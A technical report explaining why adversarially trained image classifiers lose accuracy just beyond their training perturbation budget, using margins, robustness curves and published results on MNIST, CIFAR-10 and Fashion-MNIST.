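# Why the accuracy of adversarially trained classifiers drops beyond the perturbation size they were trained on

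## Adversarial training, margins and the robustness curve

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered slightly so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong. In images, the change can be too faint for a person to notice. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, found such changes by searching for the one that most increased a network's prediction error, and showed that the same change could fool a second network trained on different data. The most common defence is adversarial training, in which developers attack the model throughout training and make it learn from the attacked images. They must set a limit, called the training budget, on how far an attack may change an image. When attacks on the finished model go slightly past that limit, its accuracy collapses on some datasets, while on others it declines steadily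 as the attacks get larger.

The perturbation, written δ, is the change added to an image, and a norm measures its size. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any one pixel value, so under an ℓ∞ limit of ε an attack can alter every pixel at once, each by at most ε. The ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length of the whole change. MNIST is a dataset of handwritten digits with 28 × 28 pixels and grey values from 0 to 1. Shifting all 784 pixels of an MNIST image by 0.1 gives a perturbation of ℓ∞ size 0.1 and ℓ2 size 2.8, while shifting one pixel by 0.5 gives a size of 0.5 in both norms. The usual ℓ∞ limit is 0.3 on MNIST and 8/255, or about 0.03, on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs in ten classes.

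### Adversarial training as a min-max problem

The idea of training on adversarial examples is nearly as old as the examples themselves. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, already did it, with a fast method for generating them. The form in use today comes from Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, who wrote the task as one optimisation problem inside another:

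$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\Big]$$

θ stands for the model's weights, x for an image, y for its correct label, and L for the loss, a number that grows as the prediction moves away from the label. The inner maximization is the attack, which searches for the perturbation of size at most ε that gives the highest loss on the image. The outer minimization is training, which searches for the weights that keep the average of these worst-case losses low. When ε = 0, the formula reduces to ordinary training.

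Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a deep network, so training relies on an approximation, projected gradient descent (PGD). One training step on MNIST, with the settings of Mądry and colleagues, goes as follows. The program takes a batch of images and moves each one to a random starting point within 0.3 of the original. It computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, which gives the direction in which to change each pixel to raise the loss, and moves every pixel by 0.01 in that direction. Any pixel that has strayed more than 0.3 from its original value goes back to the limit; this is the projection. In symbols, with step size α and projection Π,

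$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}\,\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y)\big)$$

After 40 such moves, the program computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights and updates them to reduce the loss, using only the perturbed images. On CIFAR-10, the attack takes 7 moves of 2/255 and limits the total perturbation to 8/255.

Lowering the loss at one attacked point may not lower the worst-case loss, since the worst point may shift once the weights change. Danskin's theorem guarantees that it does for smooth functions and exact maximisers. Mądry and colleagues trained networks that met neither condition, but the adversarial loss still fell consistently during training. They also restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the final losses were tightly concentrated. This supports treating the loss PGD reaches as a decent approximation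 of the true maximum, though it can't rule out an isolated point with a much higher loss.

The repeated steps matter because a one-step attack produces a narrow set of perturbations. At large perturbation budgets, networks trained on a one-step attack overfitted to that set and had no robustness to PGD. An ordinarily trained MNIST network with 99.2% accuracy on clean (unperturbed) images fell to 6.4% under a one-step attack at ε = 0.3, while a network trained with PGD kept more than 89% accuracy under much stronger attacks.

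In *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019) proposed TRADES, a variant of adversarial training that keeps the ordinary loss on the clean image and adds a penalty for the largest change in the model's prediction that a perturbation within ε can cause. The penalty's weight controls the trade-off between clean accuracy and robustness. On CIFAR-10, raising the weight from 1 to 6 lowered clean accuracy from 88.64% to 84.92% and raised accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack from 49.14% to 56.61%.

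### From margins to the curve

The usual score for such a model is its robust accuracy at a test budget ε: the share of test examples that it classifies correctly under every perturbation of size ε or less. The test budget can differ from the training budget, and this report is about what happens when it is larger.

Each example has a margin, the size of the smallest perturbation that makes the model misclassify it. Ding, Sharma and colleagues (2018), in *MMA Training*, define it as

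$$d_\theta(x,y) = \min \|\delta\| \quad \text{such that the model misclassifies } x+\delta$$

and call the minimising δ the "shortest successful perturbation". An example that the model gets wrong without any help has margin zero. For all others the margin is the distance from the image to the decision boundary, the surface in the space of images where the correct label stops having the highest score. (An exact tie counts as an error, so a perturbation that just reaches the boundary succeeds.) The margin depends on the weights θ, so it changes as training proceeds, and it depends on the norm.

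Now fix a test budget ε and take any test example. If its margin is greater than ε, no perturbation within the budget can fool the model, because the smallest one that works is too big. If its margin is ε or less, the shortest successful perturbation fits inside the budget and the example is lost. Robust accuracy is therefore nothing more than a count of margins. Writing ρ(ε) for robust accuracy on n test examples,

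$$\rho(\varepsilon) = \frac{1}{n}\,\#\{\,i : d_\theta(x_i,y_i) > \varepsilon\,\}$$

which is how Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, write it, up to notation. Plotted against ε, this is the model's robustness curve. Göpfert, Göpfert and Hammer (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness Curves*, introduced the term for the mirror image, robust error against ε, which rises where robust accuracy falls.

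The robustness curve starts at clean accuracy and never rises as the perturbation budget grows. Between budgets a and b, it drops by exactly the share of examples whose margins are greater than a and at most b. If the margins have a density p, the slope of the curve at ε is −p(ε), so the curve drops sharply where many margins lie in a narrow band and gently where they are spread out. The area under the whole curve is the mean margin.

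Ten test points are enough to see this. Suppose two models, both trained at ε = 0.3, have these margins (in a norm whose units don't matter for the example):

- Model A: 0, 0.05, 0.31, 0.32, 0.33, 0.34, 0.35, 0.36, 0.38, 0.6
- Model B: 0, 0.05, 0.31, 0.45, 0.5, 0.6, 0.7, 0.8, 0.9, 1.0

Counting the margins above each test budget gives the two curves:

| Test budget | Model A | Model B |
| --- | --- | --- |
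| 0 | 90% | 90% |
| 0.1 | 80% | 80% |
| 0.3 | 80% | 80% |
| 0.35 | 30% | 70% |
| 0.4 | 10% | 70% |
| 0.6 | 0% | 40% |

Models A and B have the same accuracy at every perturbation size up to the training budget of 0.3. Each misclassifies one clean image and loses one more to a small perturbation. Zhang and colleagues split robust error in the same way, into natural error (margins of zero) and boundary error (margins above zero but within the budget). At 0.3, each part is 10% for both models. Between 0.3 and 0.4, model A loses seven more examples and model B loses one. The mean margin is 0.304 for model A and 0.531 for model B.

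Robust accuracy at one budget therefore doesn't show how quickly accuracy falls at larger ones. RobustBench, the standard public leaderboard, tests each category of models at one fixed ε. Of the CIFAR-10 models that *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) took from it, the most robust has 93.6% clean accuracy and 75.28% robust accuracy at 8/255. This means that 6.4% of the test images have margin zero, about 18% have margins up to 8/255, and the remaining three quarters have larger margins. Those larger margins could all be 9/255 or range up to 40/255, and the two scores would be the same.

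The perturbation size used for testing can also change how classifiers rank. In *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective*, Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert (2020) construct a toy case in which one classifier has a robust error of 0% at ε and 100% at 2ε, while another has 50% at both, so which one looks far better depends on the budget chosen. They also found that 12 of 22 papers on adversarial robustness from three major conferences gave results for only one budget. When Scionis and colleagues varied the ℓ2 budget on CIFAR-10, 17 of 20 defences moved by at least five places in the ranking.

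The shape of the robustness curve also depends on the norm. In an example from Göpfert and colleagues, the decision boundary is a parabola and every data point lies at ℓ2 distance exactly 1 from it. The error therefore jumps from zero to one at a single ℓ2 threshold, but the points' ℓ∞ distances vary, so the ℓ∞ curve climbs in steps. This can't happen with linear classifiers, because changing the norm only stretches or compresses the curve. With neural networks, accuracy that drops sharply in the norm used for training needn't drop sharply in another.

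### Attacks give an upper bound

Unlike the margins considered so far, a real network's margins are unknown. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) notes that computing robust accuracy is NP-hard in general, so evaluators estimate it with attacks. PGD works at one budget at a time, so evaluators must rerun it for each ε to trace a curve. A minimum-norm attack searches for the smallest perturbation that makes the network misclassify each image. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) points out that evaluators can then compute the curve efficiently by sorting the distances the attack finds and sweeping a threshold across them.

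A successful attack proves that the margin is no larger than the perturbation it used, but a failed attack doesn't prove that the margin is larger, because a better attack might have succeeded. Estimated margins are therefore either exact or too large, and the measured robustness curve lies on or above the true one at every perturbation size.

How far measured accuracy lies above true robust accuracy depends on how thorough the attack is. Mądry and colleagues tested a single MNIST model at ε = 0.3 and got 95.6% with a one-step attack, 93.2% with 40 steps of PGD, 90.4% when they restarted those 40 steps from 20 random points, and 89.3% with 100 steps and 20 restarts. Croce and Hein later combined four different attacks into an ensemble, AutoAttack, and ran it on 49 published models (*Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, 2020). Robust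 accuracy was lower than the original paper had reported for all but one model, and more than ten percentage points lower for 13 of them. Mądry's public MNIST model fell only from 89.62% to 88.50%. Another MNIST model had 99.10% accuracy under one of the four attacks and 90.85% under the ensemble.

The evidence for a cliff is stronger on its right side than on its left. If attacks bring accuracy down to 5% at some budget to the right of the cliff, the true accuracy there is 5% or less. The plateau on the left is open to doubt. Carlini and colleagues warn that a model can overfit to the attack used in training, for instance by making its gradients useless to that attack, and that testing with the same attack is then likely to overstate robustness. If the test overstated robustness only within the training budget, margins well below ε would appear to lie just above it, and the plot would show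 a cliff that the model doesn't have.

For the well-studied MNIST models, this probably isn't the main explanation, because the ensemble lowered Mądry's result only slightly. For one model trained to make proofs of robustness feasible, Croce and Hein list a verified lower bound of 93.32% and an attack estimate of 93.96%, so the true value lies within a range of less than one percentage point. But a sharp break in a curve from a single PGD attack deserves some suspicion until a different attack has reproduced it.

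### What a sharp drop leaves to explain

The identity between robust accuracy and margins allows us to restate "accuracy collapses just past the training budget" as "many margins lie just past the training budget", but it does not explain why either is true.

On MNIST, some of the drop is unavoidable. Carlini and colleagues observe that an attack that may change every pixel by 0.5 can turn any image into the same uniform grey, so no classifier can do better than guess. With ten classes of roughly equal size, robust accuracy at 0.5 can't be much above 10%. A model that truly has 88% at 0.3 must therefore lose more than three quarters of the test set between 0.3 and 0.5, however it was trained. Even if those losses were spread evenly over the interval, accuracy would fall by almost four points for every 0.01 increase in perturbation size. Only a steeper drop, or one right at the start of the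 interval, needs further explanation. On CIFAR-10, an attack needs about sixteen times the 8/255 budget to turn every image grey, so this argument doesn't imply a drop near 8/255.

Early evidence suggests that the training budget ε affects the shape of the robustness curve. Mądry and colleagues noted a sharp drop in accuracy shortly after the budget of 0.3 for their MNIST model, and Risse and colleagues found a change of slope near the budget on two datasets. The min-max formula contains only perturbations up to ε. This explains why training would push margins past ε, but it doesn't obviously explain why they would end up just beyond it rather than far away. Do margins lie just beyond ε, and if so, why?

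## How steep the drop is on different datasets

Mądry and colleagues noted a sharp drop in accuracy on MNIST shortly after a budget of 0.3. They also plotted accuracy against the test budget for a CIFAR-10 network trained at 8/255, but did not note a sharp drop there.

Those plots cover one model per dataset. Ding and colleagues trained models at several budgets on both datasets and in both norms, and attacked every model at every test budget. For each image and budget, they ran 100-step PGD from 50 random starting points on MNIST and 10 on CIFAR-10. Half of these runs raised the usual loss, and half raised the score of the strongest wrong class relative to the correct one. They then added transfer attacks, testing each model on the perturbations PGD had found for all the others. In the ℓ∞ norm this makes 900 attacks per MNIST image and 320 per CIFAR-10 image, and an image counts as robust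 only if all of them fail. Below, PGD-0.2 means a model trained with PGD at a fixed budget of 0.2, and PGD-8 means a CIFAR-10 model trained the same way at 8/255.

### MNIST

Robust accuracy on MNIST under ℓ∞ attacks, in percent:

| Model | Clean | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Undefended | 99.21 | 73.58 | 2.31 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| PGD-0.1 | 99.40 | 96.35 | 48.51 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
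| PGD-0.2 | 99.22 | 97.44 | 92.12 | 0.84 | 0.00 |
| PGD-0.3 | 98.96 | 97.90 | 96.00 | 91.76 | 0.22 |
| Mądry's model (0.3) | 98.53 | 97.08 | 94.83 | 89.64 | 0.11 |
| TRADES (0.3) | 99.47 | 98.81 | 97.27 | 94.11 | 0.05 |

The PGD-0.2 model loses 7 percentage points of accuracy between clean images and its training budget of 0.2, and another 91 points between 0.2 and 0.3. The PGD-0.3 model follows almost exactly the same pattern, with its steep drop between 0.3 and 0.4. TRADES has a different objective, but its accuracy also falls from 94.11% to 0.05% between 0.3 and 0.4, so the drop isn't specific to training on PGD examples alone.

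Accuracy collapses just past the training budget for the models trained at 0.2 and 0.3, but it falls more gradually for PGD-0.1. There is still a clear break at 0.1, since the model loses only 3 points up to that budget. It classifies 48.51% of images correctly at 0.2, then loses the rest of its accuracy between 0.2 and 0.3. About half of the test images therefore have margins between one and two times the training budget, and nearly all the others have margins between two and three times the budget.

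On MNIST, the undefended model's accuracy falls by 71 points between 0.1 and 0.2, which is steeper than any drop in the PGD-0.1 row. Adversarial training therefore moved an existing steep fall to larger perturbations, and made it steeper for the models trained at 0.2 and 0.3.

At a perturbation size of 0.5, any classifier's accuracy must drop because the attacker can turn every image grey. The images don't force the drop at 0.3, where the PGD-0.3 model gets 91.76% right and PGD-0.2 gets 0.84%, with the same architecture, training images and attacks. In *Attacking the Madry Defense Model with L1-Based Adversarial Examples*, Sharma and Chen (2017) retrained Mądry's network at different perturbation sizes and tested each version only at the size it was trained on. Accuracy was 95.53% at 0.1, 92.65% at 0.2 and 91.14% at 0.3. Using the model trained for each size would lose about 4 points over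 this range, whereas using PGD-0.1 throughout would lose 96. The images don't force the drop at 0.4 either, since a model that Ding and colleagues trained at that size keeps 77% accuracy.

These numbers are for the ℓ∞ norm. In the ℓ2 norm, the fall on MNIST is gentler:

| Model | Clean | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Undefended | 99.21 | 86.61 | 22.78 | 0.59 | 0.00 |
| PGD-1.0 | 99.30 | 95.06 | 46.84 | 2.71 | 0.00 |
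| PGD-2.0 | 98.76 | 94.82 | 72.70 | 14.20 | 0.21 |
| PGD-3.0 | 97.14 | 90.01 | 71.03 | 38.93 | 4.71 |

Each of the three trained models still loses the most accuracy in the interval right after its own training budget, but accuracy no longer stays nearly flat up to that point. PGD-2.0 has lost 26 points when the attack reaches 2, and PGD-3.0 has lost 58 when it reaches 3. The undefended model has the largest drop over a single interval in the table, losing 64 points between 1 and 2. In this norm, a larger training budget spreads the drop over a wider range of attack sizes, whereas in the ℓ∞ norm it shifted the drop to larger attacks without spreading it out.

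### CIFAR-10

Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 under ℓ∞ attacks, in percent, with test budgets in units of 1/255:

| Model | Clean | 4 | 8 | 12 | 16 | 20 | 24 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PGD-4 | 90.44 | 66.31 | 33.49 | 12.22 | 3.01 | 0.75 | 0.24 |
| PGD-8 | 85.14 | 67.73 | 46.47 | 26.63 | 12.33 | 4.69 | 1.56 |
| PGD-12 | 77.86 | 63.88 | 48.22 | 32.13 | 18.67 | 9.48 | 4.05 |
| PGD-16 | 68.86 | 57.99 | 46.09 | 33.64 | 22.73 | 13.37 | 7.01 |
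| TRADES | 84.92 | 70.96 | 52.92 | 33.04 | 18.23 | 8.34 | 3.57 |
| Undefended | 94.92 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

PGD-8 loses accuracy about as fast within its training budget of 8/255 as beyond it, so its row doesn't show where the budget ends. The model loses 39 points between clean images and 8/255, and 34 between 8/255 and 16/255. The largest drop over a single interval is 21 points, between 4/255 and 8/255, which is inside the budget. The next interval, from 8/255 to 12/255, has a drop of 20 points. Measurements spaced 4/255 apart could miss a small change in slope, but any sudden drop between 8/255 and 12/255 would have to fit within those 20 points. The TRADES curve is a few points higher and has much the same shape.

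On CIFAR-10, the undefended network's accuracy falls from 94.92% to zero before the attack reaches 4/255. No adversarially trained model in the table loses accuracy nearly as fast, and the drop is more gradual for models trained with larger budgets. The worst loss over any interval of 4/255 is 33 points for PGD-4, 21 for PGD-8, 16 for PGD-12 and 12 for PGD-16. This is partly because PGD-16 starts from a clean accuracy of only 68.86% and so has less to lose. On MNIST in the ℓ∞ norm, the drop is steeper for models trained with larger budgets, with a worst loss over any interval of 0.1 of 49 points for PGD-0.1 and 91 or 92 for PGD-0.2 and PGD-0.3.

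The two datasets have such different budgets that comparing slopes directly means little. A fairer comparison multiplies the training budget by the same factor everywhere. Ding and colleagues' grids allow a factor of 1.5 in all four settings:

| Setting | Training budget | Accuracy at that budget | Accuracy at 1.5 times the budget | Accuracy there of a model trained for it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
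| MNIST, ℓ∞ | 0.2 | 92.12% | 0.84% | 91.76% |
| MNIST, ℓ2 | 2 | 72.70% | 14.20% | 38.93% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ | 8/255 | 46.47% | 26.63% | 32.13% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 | 1 | 46.08% | 26.05% | 33.72% |

When the attack exceeds the training budget by half, the MNIST ℓ∞ model loses 99% of its robust accuracy, the MNIST ℓ2 model loses 80%, and both CIFAR-10 models lose 43%. The last column separates the loss that occurs because larger perturbations make the task harder for any model from the loss that occurs because the model wasn't trained on them. On MNIST in the ℓ∞ norm, practically the whole loss comes from the lack of training on larger perturbations. On CIFAR-10, most of it comes from the harder task. PGD-8 loses 20 points between 8/255 and 12/255, and training for 12/255 would have prevented fewer than 6 points of that loss.

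Ding and colleagues had models trained at different perturbation budgets vote on each image. They trained the models with a variant of PGD training in which the budget grows from zero over the first 50 epochs. On CIFAR-10, the vote did about as well at 8/255 as the single model trained at that budget, with 48.21% accuracy against 46.19%. On MNIST the vote failed, with 7.96% accuracy at 0.3 against 90.09% for the model trained at 0.3. They attribute the failure to the "very sharp robustness drop" of MNIST models past their training budgets. At 0.3, the accuracy of the models trained at 0.1 and 0.2 has collapsed completely, so they can spoil the vote.

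The two MNIST rows use the same images and architecture, but changing the norm makes a large difference to how steeply accuracy drops, so the dataset alone can't explain the drop. On CIFAR-10, changing the norm makes almost no difference, and the puzzle is instead why the model misclassifies so many images at perturbations well below the size it was trained on.

### Whether the attack could produce these shapes

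Robust accuracy measured with attacks is an upper bound, because an attack can miss perturbations that would succeed. These misses can make a sharp drop look gradual. If the attack finds only perturbations that are larger than necessary, every image appears to withstand larger perturbations than it does, and the curve stretches to the right. If the attack fails on some images however large the budget, the curve levels off above zero.

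Johnson and Rim (2026) give an example of stretching in *Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions*. They attacked an undefended MNIST network and measured each perturbation as a fraction of the image's own ℓ2 length. At a fraction of 0.1, twenty runs of PGD with 1,000 steps each fooled the network on 9.79% of examples, while the AutoAttack ensemble fooled it on 28.01%. AutoAttack already fooled it on 11.08% at a fraction of 0.075. PGD alone would therefore have placed this part of the curve at least a third too far to the right, even though the attack was long and the network had no defence.

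The second effect appears in *Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization* by Zou, Zhao and colleagues (2026). They trained a small CIFAR-10 network by reinforcement learning. The network picks a class for each image and gets a reward if the class is right, but half the time the program picks a class at random instead. The network saw no adversarial examples during training. Under ℓ2 PGD with 250 steps, its accuracy was 74.98% at a budget of 0.25 and still 55.77% at 7.0. It fell by only one point when the budget doubled from 1.0 to 2.0. That would be unusually high robustness, since none of the CIFAR-10 networks that Ding and colleagues trained against ℓ2 attacks keeps more than 26% at 2.0.

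It isn't real, and the paper's own ℓ∞ results are enough to prove it. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 pixel values. A perturbation that changes each of them by at most 8/255 has an ℓ2 length of at most

$$\frac{8}{255}\sqrt{3072} \approx 1.74$$

so any successful ℓ∞ attack at 8/255 is also a successful ℓ2 attack at 2.0. Zou and colleagues' ℓ∞ attack brought the network down to 15.76% at 8/255. Its true ℓ2 accuracy at 2.0 can't be higher than that, yet ℓ2 PGD put it at 69.05%. The same conversion works at other budgets:

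| ℓ2 budget | Accuracy under ℓ2 PGD | Ceiling implied by ℓ∞ PGD |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 71.17% | 71.88% |
| 1.0 | 70.11% | 49.28% |
| 2.0 | 69.05% | 15.76% |
| 3.5 | 65.52% | 4.18% |

The nearly flat curve obscures a steep one, on which accuracy falls by at least 55 points between perturbation sizes of 0.5 and 2.0 if the first entry is about right.

Other results in the paper are consistent with this. Perturbations with a budget of 7.0 that PGD found on an ordinary network of the same architecture reduced the reinforcement-learning network's accuracy to 8.29%. In a separate test, AutoAttack's first component left it with 16.71%, against 15.42% for the ordinary network. A larger network, ResNet-18, kept 46.08% at 7.0 with ordinary training and 28.47% after adversarial training. When adversarial training appears to make a network that much less robust, the attack is probably measuring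 something other than margins.

Zou and colleagues traced the failure to the gradients. On the ordinary network, successive PGD steps pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8. On the reinforcement-learning network the similarity was about −0.2, so each step partly undid the one before. With their step length of 0.3, 250 steps in the same direction would cover a distance of 75, far more than any budget in the test, but 250 steps at right angles to one another would cover only 0.3 × √250, or about 4.7. Such an attack would never reach the edge of a budget of 7.0, so a larger budget would make no difference. Zou and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning makes adversarial examples harder to find but does not remove them.

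One of the original curves from Mądry and colleagues probably has a similar flaw. They attacked their ℓ∞-trained MNIST network with ℓ2 PGD and reported quite good accuracy even at an ℓ2 budget of 4.5. Sharma and Chen attacked the released network without using its gradients, by transferring adversarial examples built on three undefended networks. Their method keeps both the ℓ2 length and the sum of the absolute pixel changes small. In one setting, these examples fooled the defended network on 94.5% of 1,000 test images, and the successful perturbations had an average ℓ2 length of 4.19. Many of the network's ℓ2 margins must therefore be smaller than the PGD curve suggested.

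These problems don't undermine the MNIST side of the contrast with CIFAR-10, where only the plateau before the cliff was open to doubt. Stronger attacks have lowered accuracy only slightly, both on the plateau and beyond the cliff. Adding transfer attacks lowered PGD-0.3's accuracy from 91.86% to 91.76% at a budget of 0.3, and from 2.03% to 0.22% at 0.4. AutoAttack lowered the accuracy of Mądry's model by about one percentage point at 0.3.

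On CIFAR-10, the concern is that a weak attack has made a steep drop look gradual. Successful attacks on PGD-8 at 8/255 prove that it loses at least 39 points within its budget, and a better attack could only add to that loss. A better attack could also make the curve steeper past 8/255, but at most 46 points are left to lose there, half as many as on MNIST. There is also little sign that the attacks missed much. Transfer attacks lowered PGD-8's accuracy by no more than 0.06 points at any test budget, though they can expose weak attacks on this dataset. When Ding and colleagues added them to the evaluation of one network trained with MMA, which sets a separate budget for each example, its accuracy at 32/255 fell from 9.76% to 0.45%, and a gap that large would have been visible for PGD-8 too.

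Transfer attacks from other PGD runs may miss the same adversarial examples that PGD misses, though, so the measured accuracies are probably still a few points too high. For example, the TRADES model's accuracy at 8/255 was 56.61% under a 20-step attack but 52.92% under Ding and colleagues' larger set of attacks. An error of that size shifts the accuracy curve but doesn't change its overall shape.

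### Measurements from 2026

Durgule (2026), in *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, tested the pattern on Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of 28 × 28 greyscale images of clothing in ten classes. Durgule trained three versions of a small convolutional network, one on clean images only and two on an equal mix of clean and PGD losses, with ℓ∞ budgets of 0.1 and 0.2. The attack used 20 steps and three random restarts.

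| Model | Clean | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Undefended | 91.61% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Trained at 0.1 | 86.02% | 72.98% | 8.35% |
| Trained at 0.2 | 84.43% | 75.26% | 68.24% |

The model trained at 0.1 loses 13 points of accuracy as the perturbation grows to 0.1, and another 65 between 0.1 and 0.2, where its accuracy is 8.35%. The corresponding MNIST model still has 48.51% at twice its budget. As on MNIST, the images themselves don't explain the drop, because the model trained at 0.2 still classifies 68.24% of them correctly at 0.2. The steep drop therefore isn't limited to handwritten digits. Durgule didn't test beyond 0.2, so we don't know whether the second model's accuracy also drops steeply past its budget. AutoAttack might somewhat lower the scores within the budgets. It can only lower the 8.35% as well, which would make the drop larger.

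On CIFAR-10, Zou and colleagues adversarially trained a version of their small network, using TRADES and a one-step attack at 3/255, and tested it under ℓ∞ PGD. Its accuracy was 77.59% at 2/255, 58.59% at 4/255, 25.08% at 8/255 and 1.44% at 16/255. For each additional 1/255, it lost an average of 9.5 points between 2/255 and 4/255, 8.4 between 4/255 and 8/255, and 3.0 between 8/255 and 16/255, with no abrupt change near 3/255. A version that combined adversarial training with reinforcement learning also declined steadily but scored higher, with 38.49% at 8/255. These accuracies may be too high, since even the undefended network kept 47.93% at 4/255 in this test, while Ding and colleagues' undefended network fell to zero at that size. The networks differ, but a weak attack may account for some of the gap.

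The pattern holds in both of these newer studies, though only for small networks. Among the strongest CIFAR-10 models, the one with 75.28% robust accuracy at 8/255 loses less than half as many points up to that perturbation size as PGD-8 does. It therefore has enough accuracy left for a steep drop beyond 8/255 that PGD-8 couldn't have had. Only a test at 12/255 or 16/255 would show whether that drop occurs.

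Durgule also measured the loss during the attack, using 3,000 images that each model classified correctly when clean. PGD at a budget of 0.1 raised the average loss to nearly the same level for both adversarially trained models, with a difference of only 0.052 after 20 steps. At a budget of 0.2, their accuracies differed by 60 points. If training never goes past 0.1, the loss it minimizes can therefore be almost the same for two models with very different accuracies at 0.2.

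## What the training loss rewards beyond the budget

Durgule's comparison suggests one explanation for the drop. Once no perturbation within the training budget ε can fool the model on an example, a larger margin lowers the loss only slightly, so training does little to move the decision boundary further from that example.

### The logistic loss on both sides of ε

The logistic loss is the two-class form of cross-entropy, the loss that most classifiers use. For an example with margin m, its adversarial version is

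$$\log\big(1+\exp(-s(m-\varepsilon))\big)$$

where s is the steepness of the model's score, meaning how far the score for the correct class falls, relative to the other class, per unit of perturbation. The clean image starts with a lead of sm, the worst perturbation within the budget takes away sε, and the loss depends on what remains. For a linear classifier under ℓ2 attacks the formula is exact, as Charles, Wright and colleagues (2019) prove in *Convergence and Margin of Adversarial Training on Separable Data*, and s is the length of the weight vector. A deep network's score doesn't fall at a constant rate, so there the formula is a simplification.

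With ε = 0.3, the loss takes these values:

| Margin | s = 20 | s = 50 | s = 100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.2 | 2.127 | 5.007 | 10.000 |
| 0.3 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| 0.35 | 0.313 | 0.079 | 0.007 |
| 0.4 | 0.127 | 0.007 | 0.00005 |
| 0.5 | 0.018 | 0.00005 | 0.000000002 |

At s = 20, raising the margin from 0.2 to 0.3 lowers the loss by 1.43. Raising it to 0.4 lowers the loss by another 0.57, and raising it to 0.5 by only 0.11 more. A larger s removes most of the remaining reward. At s = 100, an example with margin 0.35 has a loss of 0.007, so moving the boundary further away can lower the loss by at most 0.007.

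The loss depends only on the product s(m − ε). For an example with margin 0.35, doubling s from 20 to 40 lowers the loss from 0.313 to 0.127, exactly as much as raising the margin to 0.4 would. Doubling the weights in the last layer doubles s without moving the decision boundary. Training can therefore keep lowering the loss on safe examples (those with margins above ε) without enlarging any margin. Unsafe examples limit how much training can increase s, because a larger s raises their loss, as the row for 0.2 shows.

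Something similar holds with ten classes. Ding and colleagues prove that the gradient of the cross-entropy loss equals the gradient of a smoothed score difference multiplied by the total probability the model gives to the wrong classes. If the model still gives the correct class a probability of 98% on the attacked image, the gradient of the score difference is multiplied by 0.02.

### What one training step does to a margin

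A theorem by Ding and colleagues shows what the training loss pushes the model to change. They measure loss as the highest score among the wrong classes minus the score of the correct class, which is negative when the model is right and zero on the decision boundary.

Suppose a training step lowers the worst loss within ε on some example from ρ to a smaller value. Before the step, a perturbation of size ε or less could raise the loss to ρ. After the step, none can. The smallest perturbation that raises the loss to ρ has therefore grown, and is now larger than ε. How this distance relates to the margin depends on the sign of ρ:

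- If the margin equals ε, then ρ is zero. The distance is the margin itself, so the step increases the margin.
- If the margin is larger than ε, then ρ is zero or negative. The loss reaches ρ no later than it reaches zero, so the distance is a lower bound on the margin, and the step raises this lower bound.
- If the margin is smaller than ε, then ρ is zero or positive. The distance is an upper bound on the margin, and raising an upper bound guarantees nothing about the margin.

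To illustrate the trouble with an unsafe example, Ding and colleagues draw its loss in one dimension as a curve that rises with the perturbation size δ. Suppose the budget ε is 0.3 and the loss is 5(δ − 0.2). The loss is then zero at the margin, 0.2, and 0.5 at the budget. One training step might change the curve to 5(δ − 0.26), and another to δ − 0.1. Both steps lower the loss at the budget to 0.2, but the first increases the margin to 0.26 and the second reduces it to 0.1. The second step flattens the curve, so the model becomes less wrong on the attacked image and less confident on the clean one.

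Ding and colleagues concentrate on unsafe examples, but the drop past the budget depends on the safe ones. The guarantee for safe examples is also weak, because the theorem ensures only that their margin stays above ε. The margin can shrink even when its lower bound rises. Suppose ε is 0.3 and the loss at perturbation size δ is δ − 0.6 before a training step, so the margin is 0.6 and the loss at 0.3 is −0.3. After the step, suppose the loss at 0.3 is −0.5 and rises from there with slope 5, crossing zero at 0.4. The step has improved the training loss. It has also raised the lower bound, which is the perturbation size at which the loss reaches −0.3, from 0.3 to 0.34. Yet the margin has fallen from 0.6 to 0.4.

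The theorem covers one example at a time and assumes the step lowers that example's loss, but a real step averages over a batch and can raise the loss on some images. The theorem also holds approximately for cross-entropy if the correct class keeps at least half the probability under every perturbation within ε.

### The objection from separable data

A small gradient can still move a decision boundary a long way if nothing opposes it. Li, Fang and colleagues (2020) prove this for linear classifiers in *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent Based Adversarial Training on Separable Data*. Suppose some hyperplane puts every training example on its correct side, and let γ be the largest distance such a hyperplane can keep from its nearest training example. Adversarial training with any ℓ2 budget below γ then converges in direction to the classifier that attains γ. If γ is 1 and the budget is 0.25,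 the smallest margin in the limit is four times the budget.

To see why, replace the logistic loss with the exponential loss, which behaves the same way when the loss is small. Averaged over n examples, the adversarial loss is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\exp(-s(m_i-\varepsilon)) \;=\; e^{s\varepsilon}\cdot\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\exp(-s\,m_i)$$

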